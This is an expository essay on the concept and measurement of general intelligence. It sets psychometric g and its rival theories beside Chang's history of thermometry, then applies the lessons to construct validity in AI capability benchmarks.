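*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) summarises three empirical objections to Thomson's theory raised by Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, though they should draw on few elements. Repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the others, which is hard to explain if every ability draws on elements scattered at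 random. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are robust. The brain-damage objection seems the most serious, because it concerns the randomness that Thomson's calculation depends on.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) drops that randomness. A test uses some processes that are specific to its domain, such as language or spatial thinking, and some executive processes, which direct attention and control behaviour in many domains. Tests correlate because they overlap in the executive processes. If half the variance in each of three tests came from a shared set of executive processes and half from processes specific to that test, every pair would again correlate at 0.5. This simplified version is close to Spearman's model, except that Kovacs and Conway hold that the shared part is several things rather than one. They also argue that their theory predicts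 which subtests should correlate most.

Another rival theory doesn't assume any overlap between tests. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow, which they call mutualism. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. The model comes from ecology. A lake with clean water may also have more fish and more plants. An ecologist would try to explain this by how the water, fish and plants affect one another before looking for a general factor of lake quality.

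In their equation, each ability *xᵢ* grows towards a limit *Kᵢ*, and the other abilities speed its growth and push it beyond that limit:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

Here *aᵢ* is the speed of growth and *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*. Suppose there are three abilities, every *Mᵢⱼ* is 0.2, and the limits *Kᵢ* are independent and equally variable. Solving the three equations then makes *x₁* proportional to 4*K₁* + *K₂* + *K₃*, and *x₂* proportional to *K₁* + 4*K₂* + *K₃*. On that scale, each has a variance of 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 and their covariance is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so the correlation is again 0.5.

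Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. With independent limits and no help between abilities, the correlations were close to zero. When the abilities helped one another with weights of 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well. The result also held when about 5 percent of the weights were negative, so that some abilities hindered others. Some versions of mutualism can be distinguished from factor models. For example, if the abilities help one another in a circle, no factor model gives the same correlations.

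The evidence on mutualism is mixed. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is stable from the age of three, which should be too early for mutualism to have made abilities so closely correlated. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues found that a mutualism network fitted data from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale better than a model with *g* at the top. But they had first dropped the network's links that were not statistically significant in the data, which gave it an advantage. They now think that overlap, mutualism and a few central abilities such as working memory probably all contribute.

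So psychometric *g* does not establish psychological *g*. It does count against theories on which abilities are unrelated, because those predict correlations near zero, but it gives little reason to prefer a single cause to Thomson's elements or to mutual help. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the choice with two kinds of latent variable. A set of poor thermometers will yield one factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated numbers, but it does not cause any company to do well. Factor analysis produces a number in both cases. This also complicates Flynn's classification of *g* as theory-embedded, since its measure comes from a statistical procedure and there are several incompatible theories of what it means.

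### The best case for g

*g* would hardly be worth explaining if it depended on which tests a researcher chose. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested whether it does with 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their relatives and spouses. Over about a week, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries, whose makers had different ideas about which abilities matter. One battery emphasises verbal knowledge and another spatial patterns. The researchers extracted a separate *g* from each battery, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. These correlations are between latent variables, after the model has removed what is specific to each test, so people's total scores on the batteries would agree less closely.

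*Still just 1 g* (2008) describes a replication with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations between the batteries' *g* factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar pattern puzzles. A battery therefore needs some variety for its *g* to match the others.

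This is good evidence that *g* isn't just a product of one particular battery, but it doesn't favour a single cause over other explanations. In Thomson's model, if every battery's tests sample the same pool at random, the factor behind each battery is the total of that pool, so the factors should correlate almost perfectly. The simple mutualism model with equal weights gives the same result, because it produces the same correlations as a one-factor model.

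Researchers have also extracted *g* from the same data by different statistical methods and found that the resulting scores correlate at between 0.930 and 0.999. This finding means much less than the previous one, because the scores would agree whatever caused the positive correlations in the data. Johnson and colleagues point out that the agreement follows from a theorem Samuel Wilks published in 1938. When many variables all correlate positively, any two sums of them with positive weights will correlate close to 1.

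*g* also predicts things outside the tests. Kaufman (2012) compared the general factor of cognitive tests with that of school achievement tests in two samples of 2,520 and 4,969 young people. The average correlation was 0.83, so the two factors are closely related but not identical. The Lothian Birth Cohorts study followed Scottish children into old age. According to ScienceBlog (2024), their scores at age 11 correlated at about 0.7 with their scores some seven decades later. The early scores therefore account for just under half the variance in the later ones. *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits* lists income, social position, everyday functioning, health and longevity among the other outcomes that test scores predict.

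Someone who wants to use test scores to select students or study ageing needs only the statistic. It can predict outcomes without psychological *g*, just as a price index can predict wage demands although it is only an average. The total of Thomson's elements would also predict school results, if schoolwork draws on the same elements as the tests.

Supporters of psychological *g* would have a much stronger case if they could identify its cause. They have proposed mental speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency, among others. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that such things play a major part in intelligence, but psychologists have not agreed on any of them as the single source of *g*. The genetic study reports a general dimension of genetic influence shared by many cognitive traits. This may not show that *g* has a single cause, because genes that affect processes used in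 many tests would also produce a shared genetic dimension.

### The three levels of CHC theory

A single factor has never been enough to describe a large battery of tests. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more closely with each other than their *g* loadings imply, and so do two tests of mentally rotating shapes. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the general factor accounts for perhaps half the variability in mental ability, and they argue that the rest is more than noise because parts of it correlate across batteries.

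The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy to account for this. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills people acquire by applying their reasoning to what their culture offers. Fluid intelligence peaks in early adulthood, while crystallized intelligence tends to keep growing. John Carroll later surveyed many factor analyses and sorted the abilities they had found into three levels, or strata. Floyd (2013) describes these as narrow, highly specialised abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle, and *g* alone at the top. Bryan (2020) calls CHC currently the most widely used model and says that researchers have identified upwards of 17 broad abilities, such as verbal comprehension, visuospatial processing and quantitative reasoning.

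Statistically, *g* at the top of the hierarchy is a factor of factors. Correlations among the tests yield the broad abilities, and correlations among the broad abilities yield *g*. If every test has a loading of 0.8 on its broad ability and every broad ability has a loading of 0.8 on *g*, each test's loading on *g* is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two tests of the same broad ability also correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Tests of different broad abilities are connected only through *g*, so they correlate at 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Real loadings vary more. In one of the batteries that Johnson and colleagues used, the broad abilities' loadings on *g* ranged from 0.50 for memory to 0.98 for numerical reasoning.

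There is decent evidence for the middle level. Caemmerer (2020) analysed six intelligence tests together, using data from nearly 4,000 people aged 6 to 18, and all but one of the 66 subtests belonged to the broad ability that earlier CHC classifications had assigned to it. This shows that the classification holds across tests from different publishers, but not that it is the best one. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) compared models on the 42 tests that the 436 adults had taken. The psychologist Philip Vernon's model, which divides abilities into verbal and perceptual ones, fitted substantially better than the model that divides them into fluid and crystallized intelligence. Johnson and Bouchard did not report a model based on Carroll's scheme separately because its results were so similar to those of the fluid-crystallized model.

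The hierarchy also doesn't require a single cause at the top. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated four groups of four abilities, linked by weights of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. They recovered four group factors with a general factor above them, although they had built no such factor into the simulation. Weakening the links between groups made the general factor fade. Proposals to score AGI against CHC's list of broad abilities can therefore use the list without assuming anything about what produces *g*.

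### What researchers decide before they calculate

Spearman hoped to keep theory out until the data were collected, but someone has to choose the tests. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgment because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. That decision was reasonable, but it came from a prior idea of what counts as cognitive, not from factor analysis. Flynn gave this role to a pre-theory concept. Turkheimer adds that ability tests, unlike attitude tests, have correct answers, so doing well always points in the same direction. Part of the positive manifold may therefore come from how psychologists decide what counts as an ability test.

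The choice of population can matter even more. In one of Spearman's groups of children, intelligence appeared to correlate at −0.39 with sensory discrimination after he corrected for errors of measurement. Both were strongly related to age, and when he removed its effect the correlation became +0.41. Spearman said the group was too small for either figure to mean much by itself. But the reversal depended on his judgement that age was irrelevant to the ability he wanted to measure, a judgement he could not derive from a formula. Johnson and colleagues likewise adjusted all their scores for age and sex. Researchers who extract a general factor from the scores of AI systems have to decide which variables, if any, to adjust for in the way Spearman adjusted for age.

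Turkheimer compares *g* to longitude. When it takes more than one dimension to describe the results of a test battery, people's abilities are like points on a map, and a statistician can draw the axes in any direction without losing information. If *g* is defined as the axis that accounts for the most variance, there will always be a *g*. He concludes that psychologists defined *g* into existence, much as an international conference chose the Greenwich meridian in 1884.

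The comparison goes a little too far. Nothing about the Earth favours Greenwich, but the direction of greatest variance is a fact about a given set of scores, and the *g* factors from separate batteries would not have matched so closely if each were an arbitrary direction. He is right that many other axes would describe the same scores. An employer who needs a single number to rank applicants can use *g*, but other purposes may call for other axes.

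## Why a concept and its measure develop together

Psychologists choosing between *g* and another summary of the same scores can't look up how intelligent people really are to see which summary comes closest. People who built early thermometers had the same problem with temperature. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how they dealt with it. His history is good evidence that people can start measuring something before they can define it.

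Suppose someone wants to check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang explains that the obvious test is to plot the volume of mercury against the real temperature, but this takes a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat could also settle the matter, but physicists would need trustworthy thermometers to establish the theory. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, states the problem in general terms:

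1. Researchers want to measure a quantity X.
2. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y.
3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y).
4. To discover or test f they would need values of both X and Y, and they have no values of X.

Nothing in these steps is peculiar to heat. X could be intelligence, and Y a test score.

One solution is to define a quantity as whatever the instrument measures, as Boring did for intelligence. Each instrument then measures its own quantity, so if a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer disagree, both are right. The same is true of two intelligence tests.

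Bas van Fraassen discusses a broader version of the problem in *The Problem of Coordination*, a chapter of his *Scientific Representation* (2008). An equation such as PV = rT is pure mathematics until someone links its letters to measurements. He argues that nobody can answer "What is X?" and "What counts as a measurement of X?" independently of each other. Hans Reichenbach had struggled with this in 1920. Someone who matches two sets of points can identify the points in each set beforehand, but a physicist who uses a rigid rod to identify equal lengths already needs some geometry to say what makes the rod rigid. Van Fraassen concludes that people can link mathematics to the world only where they already have something to start from, as they did with temperature through their sense of touch.

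### How temperature became a number

Early instrument makers noticed that liquid in a glass tube rises when it gets warmer and falls when it gets colder. A device like this, without numbers, is called a thermoscope, and it shows which of two things is hotter but not by how much. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch. But lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, while a thermoscope gives a single reading. Chang says that scientists sided with the thermoscope because its readings were more consistent. The NYU notes quote his "principle of respect", which requires a new standard to agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but not everywhere. Trusting the thermoscope over touch changed the everyday concept, because people could now say that someone with a fever feels cold but is actually hot.

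To put numbers on the tube, makers needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood, Edmond Halley used deep caves, and others proposed melting butter or the hottest water a hand could bear. A thermoscope that does not drift is enough to test such proposals, since its liquid should return to the same mark each time the event happens.

Boiling water was a surprisingly unreliable fixed point for thermometers. According to Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the best thermometers still disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about its boiling point in 1776, when the Royal Society appointed a committee to study the problem. Differences in air pressure explained part of the disagreement. Jean-André De Luc had also found that dissolved air affects boiling. After he spent four weeks shaking a flask to get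 the air out, the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam instead, which stays within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even over water hotter than 105°C. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam can vary too, because it can cool below 100°C without condensing if the air contains no dust. Thermometer makers had assumed that boiling happens at one temperature. They corrected this by specifying the conditions, while what they meant by temperature barely changed.

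Two fixed points do not determine what a thermometer reads between them. Each thermometer in this table reads 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with equal divisions between the two marks.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If mercury expands evenly with temperature, alcohol expands slowly at first and then faster, rising by 22, 22, 26 and 30 of its own degrees in successive quarters of the mercury scale. It is equally consistent to assume that alcohol expands evenly and that mercury expands quickly at first and then more slowly.

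De Luc tried to decide which liquid to use in a thermometer by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He thought the mixture's temperature must be halfway between the two, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer showed 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton denied this and thought the true temperature of such a mixture was higher than De Luc's figure, while René-Just Haüy, who had a different theory of heat, thought it was lower.

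Pierre-Simon Laplace went further and derived the right thermometer from theory. In 1821 he assumed that heat was a fluid called caloric. He argued that a gas with density ρ and free caloric *c* in each molecule has pressure P = K₁ρ²*c*² and temperature T = K₂ρ*c*², where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing one equation by the other gives P = KρT, so the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature. This is very nearly correct for air, although caloric does not exist.

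In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made the more modest demand that thermometers of the same type agree with each other in the same conditions. If they disagreed, that type couldn't be giving the true temperature. He tested each type by varying details of its construction and comparing the readings. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees. Regnault needed hardly any theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. He still used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to correct for the air in his apparatus's thin tubes, because a small error there made little difference.

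His test could not prove that air thermometers were right, because instruments can agree with one another and all be wrong. A thermometer he filled with sulphuric acid gas differed from an air thermometer by nearly 3 degrees at around 320°C. If all the thermometers filled with that gas had agreed with one another, he could not have used the test to decide which gas to trust.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that mentioned no substance at all. Sadi Carnot had shown that the share of heat a perfect engine turns into work depends only on the temperatures it runs between. In 1848 Thomson used this to define equal degrees: a unit of heat descending through any one of them should yield the same work. In 1854 he proposed a different definition,

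T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

where Q₁ is the heat a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. Water boils at about 373 degrees on this scale and freezes at about 273. A perfect engine running between them would give out 273/373, or 73 percent, of its heat and turn 27 percent into work.

Neither definition depends on a particular substance, but they give very different numbers. According to figures in the NYU notes, a temperature that an air thermometer reads as 200°C is about 180 by the first definition and within 0.2 degrees of 200 by the second. Thomson reached the second after James Joule suggested a relationship that made the new scale match the air thermometer. Both definitions were consistent with the theory, so the existing air-thermometer standard helped decide which concept physicists now use.

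Since nobody can build a perfect engine, Thomson and Joule had to connect the definition to real instruments. An ideal gas would keep its temperature when it flowed through a narrow opening. Real gases usually cool slightly, and from the size of this effect they calculated the error of a real gas thermometer. At 300 degrees above freezing, the air thermometer reads about 299.6.

They had relied on air thermometers to work out this correction, which looks circular. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier showed how to repeat the correction. They wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173(p/p₀)(T₀/T)³, where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. One first assumes the air thermometer is exact, estimates φ, recalibrates the thermometer, and repeats the process. At standard pressure and 300°C, φ is only about 0.00013. If T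 is initially wrong by 0.4 degrees, the resulting error in φ shifts the corrected temperature by less than a thousandth of a degree. Each round shrinks the error it starts from, so the circularity is harmless here.

Kelvin's step changed the scientific concept most. It gave temperature a true zero and a connection with work, although the everyday concept of hot and cold changed little. *History of ‘temperature’* argues that the concept matured in four stages, each with a more sophisticated type of measurement. Flynn's two levels, pre-theory and theory-embedded, leave out the stages between them. For about 250 years, people measured temperature with increasing success, using a concept that was more exact than touch but that no adequate theory yet defined.

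### Progress without a final standard

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. It consists of "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", which people create to do better by their own standards of inquiry. The idea comes from mathematics, where Newton's method, for example, uses a formula to turn a guess at an equation's solution into a better guess, then applies the same formula to the result. Science has no such formula, and Chang admits that he has left vague how people get from one stage to the next.

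When nobody can compare a measurement with the true value, Chang counts as improvement any gain in a generally recognised virtue, such as precision, consistency, scope or simplicity. The NYU notes describe two ways to make such gains. People can refine the earlier system without contradicting it, as they did when they added numbers to thermoscopes. They can also use the system to find its own faults, much as Chang can see the scratches on his glasses by looking through them.

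He also looks for convergence, where results become stable enough for others to build on. For example, a mercury thermometer cannot measure temperatures at which mercury is solid. Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers, which gave readings of around −40°C for the freezing point of mercury. None was beyond doubt, but they worked in different ways, so they were unlikely to share the same error.

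Revising a concept and its measure in light of each other does not always lead to progress, and Chang gives alchemy as an example. His cases come almost entirely from the physical sciences, and he could choose temperature knowing that it had succeeded. The history therefore shows that a concept and its measure can improve together, but it does not show that this will happen for intelligence.

His standard of progress also seems too easy to meet. A field could spend a century making its instruments more precise and consistent without learning much about what they measure. Gökhan Akbay (2025) makes roughly this accusation against intelligence testing in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*.

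### Akbay's case against intelligence testing

Akbay accepts that any young science has to build its definitions, instruments and theories out of one another. He calls the process "degenerate bootstrapping" when researchers adjust the three only to fit one another and learn little new.

Alfred Binet was trying to identify children in Paris schools who needed special classes. He and his colleague Théodore Simon called intelligence the faculty of judgment, but they had no definition precise enough to build a test from. They chose tasks for each age that the average child of that age could do, checked the results against teachers' opinions, and kept revising the tasks until Binet died in 1911.

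Lewis Terman of Stanford adapted the test for Americans in 1916. He added 40 items, removed those that were too easy or too hard, and analysed the scores of 905 children, most of them white and middle-class. The scores formed close to a bell curve, and he concluded from this that intelligence varies continuously. By 1937 he and Maud Merrill understood that they had to assume a bell curve to get equal units, which Terman compared to lifting oneself "over the fence by one's bootstraps". They also removed items that were less fair to one sex, so when boys and girls get similar average scores, this is mainly because of how Terman and Merrill chose the items. To show that the 1937 test was valid, they relied on its agreement with the 1916 version.

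Terman calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100. David Wechsler noticed that this formula could also change a child's IQ when their rank among children of the same age had not changed. A child who stayed two standard deviations below average would have an IQ of 76 at six but 84 at fourteen. Wechsler instead scored people by their distance from the average of their own age group. This removed the distortion, but it also meant that a person's IQ would stay constant for life unless their rank changed. Wechsler also objected that agreement with teachers' judgement could hardly validate Binet's test, because Binet had invented it to improve on that judgement, but he later used the same sort of evidence for his own test.

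Akbay thinks the field lacks robustness, meaning several independent ways of measuring the same thing. School grades don't count as an independent measure, because exam questions resemble test questions. Alan Kaufman built a test on theories of how the brain processes information, but critics faulted it for not measuring the broad abilities in CHC theory, which came from earlier tests. An insider's history partly supports the charge of stagnation. In *A Century of Ability Testing*, Thorndike (1990) spends four chapters on the first fifty years and one on the next fifty, and explains that progress was just as uneven.

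Some of this criticism would apply equally to thermometry. People first trusted thermoscopes because they agreed with an older standard, then used them to overrule that standard. So psychologists can reasonably validate a test against teachers' judgments and later prefer the test, provided they have some further reason to prefer it where the two disagree.

Akbay also argues that when two tests have the same factor structure, this shows only that their content is similar. That conclusion seems hasty, because Johnson and colleagues found nearly identical general factors in test batteries with different emphases, and the Cattell test's weaker agreement shows that the match was not guaranteed. Their comparison is fairly similar to Regnault's test, and like his result, it shows that the instruments agree, but not what they measure.

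Intelligence testing has produced at least one surprise, the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores, which nobody had built into the tests. This discovery would count more clearly as progress if psychologists had used it to work out what was wrong with the tests or with their idea of intelligence, as Regnault used discrepancies between thermometers to reject mercury.

Defenders of the tests usually reply that the scores predict things people care about. Akbay answers that tests predict school results partly because they resemble schoolwork, that occupational status depends heavily on school results, and that the correlation with job performance is only about 0.2. The links with health and longevity are harder to dismiss this way, since neither resembles a test, but predicting outcomes doesn't establish what the scores measure.

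Another reply comes from neuroscience. Rex Jung and Richard Haier's Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory (P-FIT), published in 2007, attributes individual differences in *g* to 14 brain areas, mostly in the parietal and frontal cortex, and to the connections between them. In early scans, people with high scores had used less brain energy while solving Raven's matrices, as if their brains were more efficient. A later study found that on harder tasks, high scorers showed more activity in the networks those tasks required.

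Akbay objects that researchers choose brain measures that correlate with IQ, so they are still using IQ to decide whether a brain measure is good. This seems acceptable in a first round, since instrument makers chose thermoscopes by checking them against the sense of touch. The circular reasoning is uninformative only if no finding about the brain could ever count against a test score, and Akbay describes none that has. He is still fairly hopeful about P-FIT, because brain research keeps producing observations that fit badly with psychologists' categories.

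### Fruitful and empty circles

The two histories suggest four conditions for a fruitful circle:

1. Researchers can use the new measure to overrule the old one, and they have a reason for doing so besides the new measure's own readings.
2. Instruments that work in different ways agree when they could have disagreed.
3. Researchers do not count as discoveries the features they built into the instrument, such as Terman's bell curve.
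4. Eventually a law connects the quantity with something outside the instruments and predicts how each instrument will err.

A field doesn't have to meet all of these at the start. Thermometry met the last one only with Kelvin, some 250 years after Sanctorius graduated an instrument with snow and a candle flame. Binet's first scale is only about 120 years old, so by that standard it is too early to call intelligence testing a dead end. But thermometry achieved much more before Kelvin than intelligence testing has so far. In 1802, for instance, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac and Dalton found that all gases expand by the same fraction for the same rise in temperature, a regularity nobody had designed into a thermometer.

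Intelligence tests may still be at the thermoscope stage. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* applies this history to psychologists' dispute over whether mental attributes are quantities or only allow comparisons of more and less. The equal units of IQ come from an assumed bell curve, so it is safest to read a score as a rank.

### The benchmark cycle in AI

AI developers go through a faster cycle. When the leading models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is saturated, and somebody makes a harder one, often by discarding every question that current models can answer. Its makers may support it by showing that its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes how optimists then take rising scores as evidence of growing intelligence, sceptics take low scores as evidence that something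 is impossible for language models, and little is learned before the new benchmark is saturated too.

A saturated measure can still be useful. A thermometer that has reached the top of its tube still works at lower temperatures, and physicists extended the temperature scale by comparing instruments where their ranges overlapped. A benchmark of questions that every current model fails has no such overlap with its predecessor. When it is released, the same models score near 100 on the old benchmark and near 0 on the new one, so nobody can tell how the two scales are related.

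Selecting questions in this way also builds in some of the results. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The test-maker tries the questions on A and keeps the 400 it fails. A now scores 0, and B should score about 60 percent. B looks far better, although the two were equal on the full set. Real models tend to fail many of the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but like Terman's equal averages for boys and girls, it comes from how the questions were chosen.

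Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence when the benchmarks contain similar questions and the models have trained on much the same text. Agreement between scores and a very different kind of measure, such as the work a system gets done for its users, would be stronger evidence. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* proposes measuring this work directly, because most people care about AGI as a possible replacement for workers in particular jobs. That would give testers a reference point outside the benchmarks. It would also lead to weaker claims about what models can do in general, which the paper presents as an advantage.

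AI research also has few laws. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that testers often rely on ad hoc metrics with no coherent theory behind them, and recommends the history of measurement as a first guide. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) adds that benchmarks contain assumptions from the dominant approach, so a new kind of learning system may be judged by assumptions its designers tried to drop. It proposes that testers derive their criteria from a claim about the mechanism behind a capability. Laplace's derivation shows the risk in this, since he reached a good instrument from a false theory and could as easily have reached a bad one. *The Evaluation Trap* does treat its criteria as candidates that still need experimental testing. When theory and benchmark conflict, either may be wrong, though *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires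 Nomological Networks* (2026) would often have researchers suspect the benchmark first.

Akbay thinks that studying interventions that change people's abilities could have helped intelligence testing avoid its circularity. AI developers have an advantage over psychologists here because they can retrain a model, remove one of its tools or limit its computing time, and see which scores change. If scores on two very different benchmarks kept rising and falling together under many such changes, this would be better evidence of a common quantity than a correlation across released models, which differ in many ways at once.

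A few writers have explicitly compared AI with thermometry. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites Chang's book for the idea that people invented temperature as a construct, and also mentions the metre, which people adopted by consensus. The comparison is fair for units and fixed points, which are partly a matter of agreement. But De Luc and Dalton agreed on where water freezes and boils, and still disagreed about the degrees in between.

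*on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a LessWrong post by a staff member of the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that agreement between instruments suggests a single cause behind their readings, especially if the instruments differ in design and agree over a wide range. Instruments that agree only over a narrow range might be tracking two properties that happen to occur together.

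The author also gives reasons to expect more trouble with AI than with heat. Which of two models is more capable can depend on the choice of tasks. Testers must decide whether they are measuring a neural network alone or the network together with the software around it. They can learn little about what a system can do from a capability score unless they also have a measure of the tasks' difficulty. A single number works for temperature because objects left in contact end up equally hot, whatever they are made of, and nobody has yet found a comparable fact about AI systems.

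## What a benchmark needs in order to measure a construct

People used thermometers for about 250 years before physicists had an adequate definition of temperature, so a benchmark may not need a finished definition either. But it does need more than a label, because anyone can write a set of questions and call it a reasoning test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers intend it to measure, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to establish it.

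The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before they release a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explains that many tests can do without it. An employer who has applicants arrange blocks only cares whether the scores predict how well the applicants will work. Construct validity matters when nobody accepts any outcome, or any list of tasks, as a fully adequate standard. General intelligence is such a case, as the conflicting standards for AGI show.

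### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the web of laws and correlations that links it to other constructs and to observations. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the current theory of anxiety fits this pattern, psychologists can be fairly confident that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

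Before testing, researchers need only a sketch of the network of laws that defines the construct, but it must be explicit enough for others to accept or reject. A psychologist who counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness may accept evidence for a test that a colleague who counts only open assault would reject. The sketch can have large gaps. Cronbach and Meehl admit that it then defines the construct in a "disturbingly loose" way, and they expect that psychologists will know precisely what anxiety is only when all the laws involving it are known.

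In an imaginary example, an intelligence test's vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities subtests correlate strongly with one another, but not with reaction time, line bisection or a test of touch. The investigator concludes that intelligence is skill with words. People with low scores also misread complicated directions and fall for bad arguments, which supports this conclusion. But then a block puzzle with instructions in mime is found to measure the same factor, so the investigator has to revise the concept again. The investigator has now changed the concept twice because of the results, without ever having a full definition.

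Cronbach and Meehl also used the thermometer as an example, almost fifty years before Chang's book. They add that anyone who changes the network to fit a surprising result has redefined the construct and must test the new version on fresh data. This requirement guards against the circularity that Akbay complains about.

With even a little theory, researchers can estimate a test's validity numerically. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36 percent. The true share would lie between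 36 and 84 percent. Researchers could not calculate the upper limit without assuming that creativity is independent of knowledge.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the construct to the conclusions people draw from scores. On their account, validity belongs to those conclusions rather than to the test, because the same score can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's version to benchmarks. Under this approach, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion if some conditions look doubtful. They need no theory of mathematical ability to conclude only that a model will solve other arithmetic problems of the same kind.

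In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

Researchers can meet this demanding standard without knowing much about the construct beforehand. An early thermometer met it because temperature existed and made the mercury rise, whatever its maker believed about heat. Finding out whether a test meets the standard is harder. If van der Maas and colleagues are right that abilities correlate because growth in one promotes growth in others, psychological *g* doesn't exist and no test can validly measure it, however well the scores predict school results.

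The same three psychologists argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a latent variable can cause differences between people without describing anything that happens within one person. Likewise, a factor that explained why some AI systems score higher than others would not show that any of them contains a general reasoning mechanism.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (March 2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. Researchers who look inside models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but he thinks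 they have found no convincing match for reasoning as a whole. He objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning without explaining what reasoning is. Kane himself thought that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to design the network before they write questions. He starts from CHC theory, the three-level map of human abilities, to design the network for reasoning. In this network, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. It should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.

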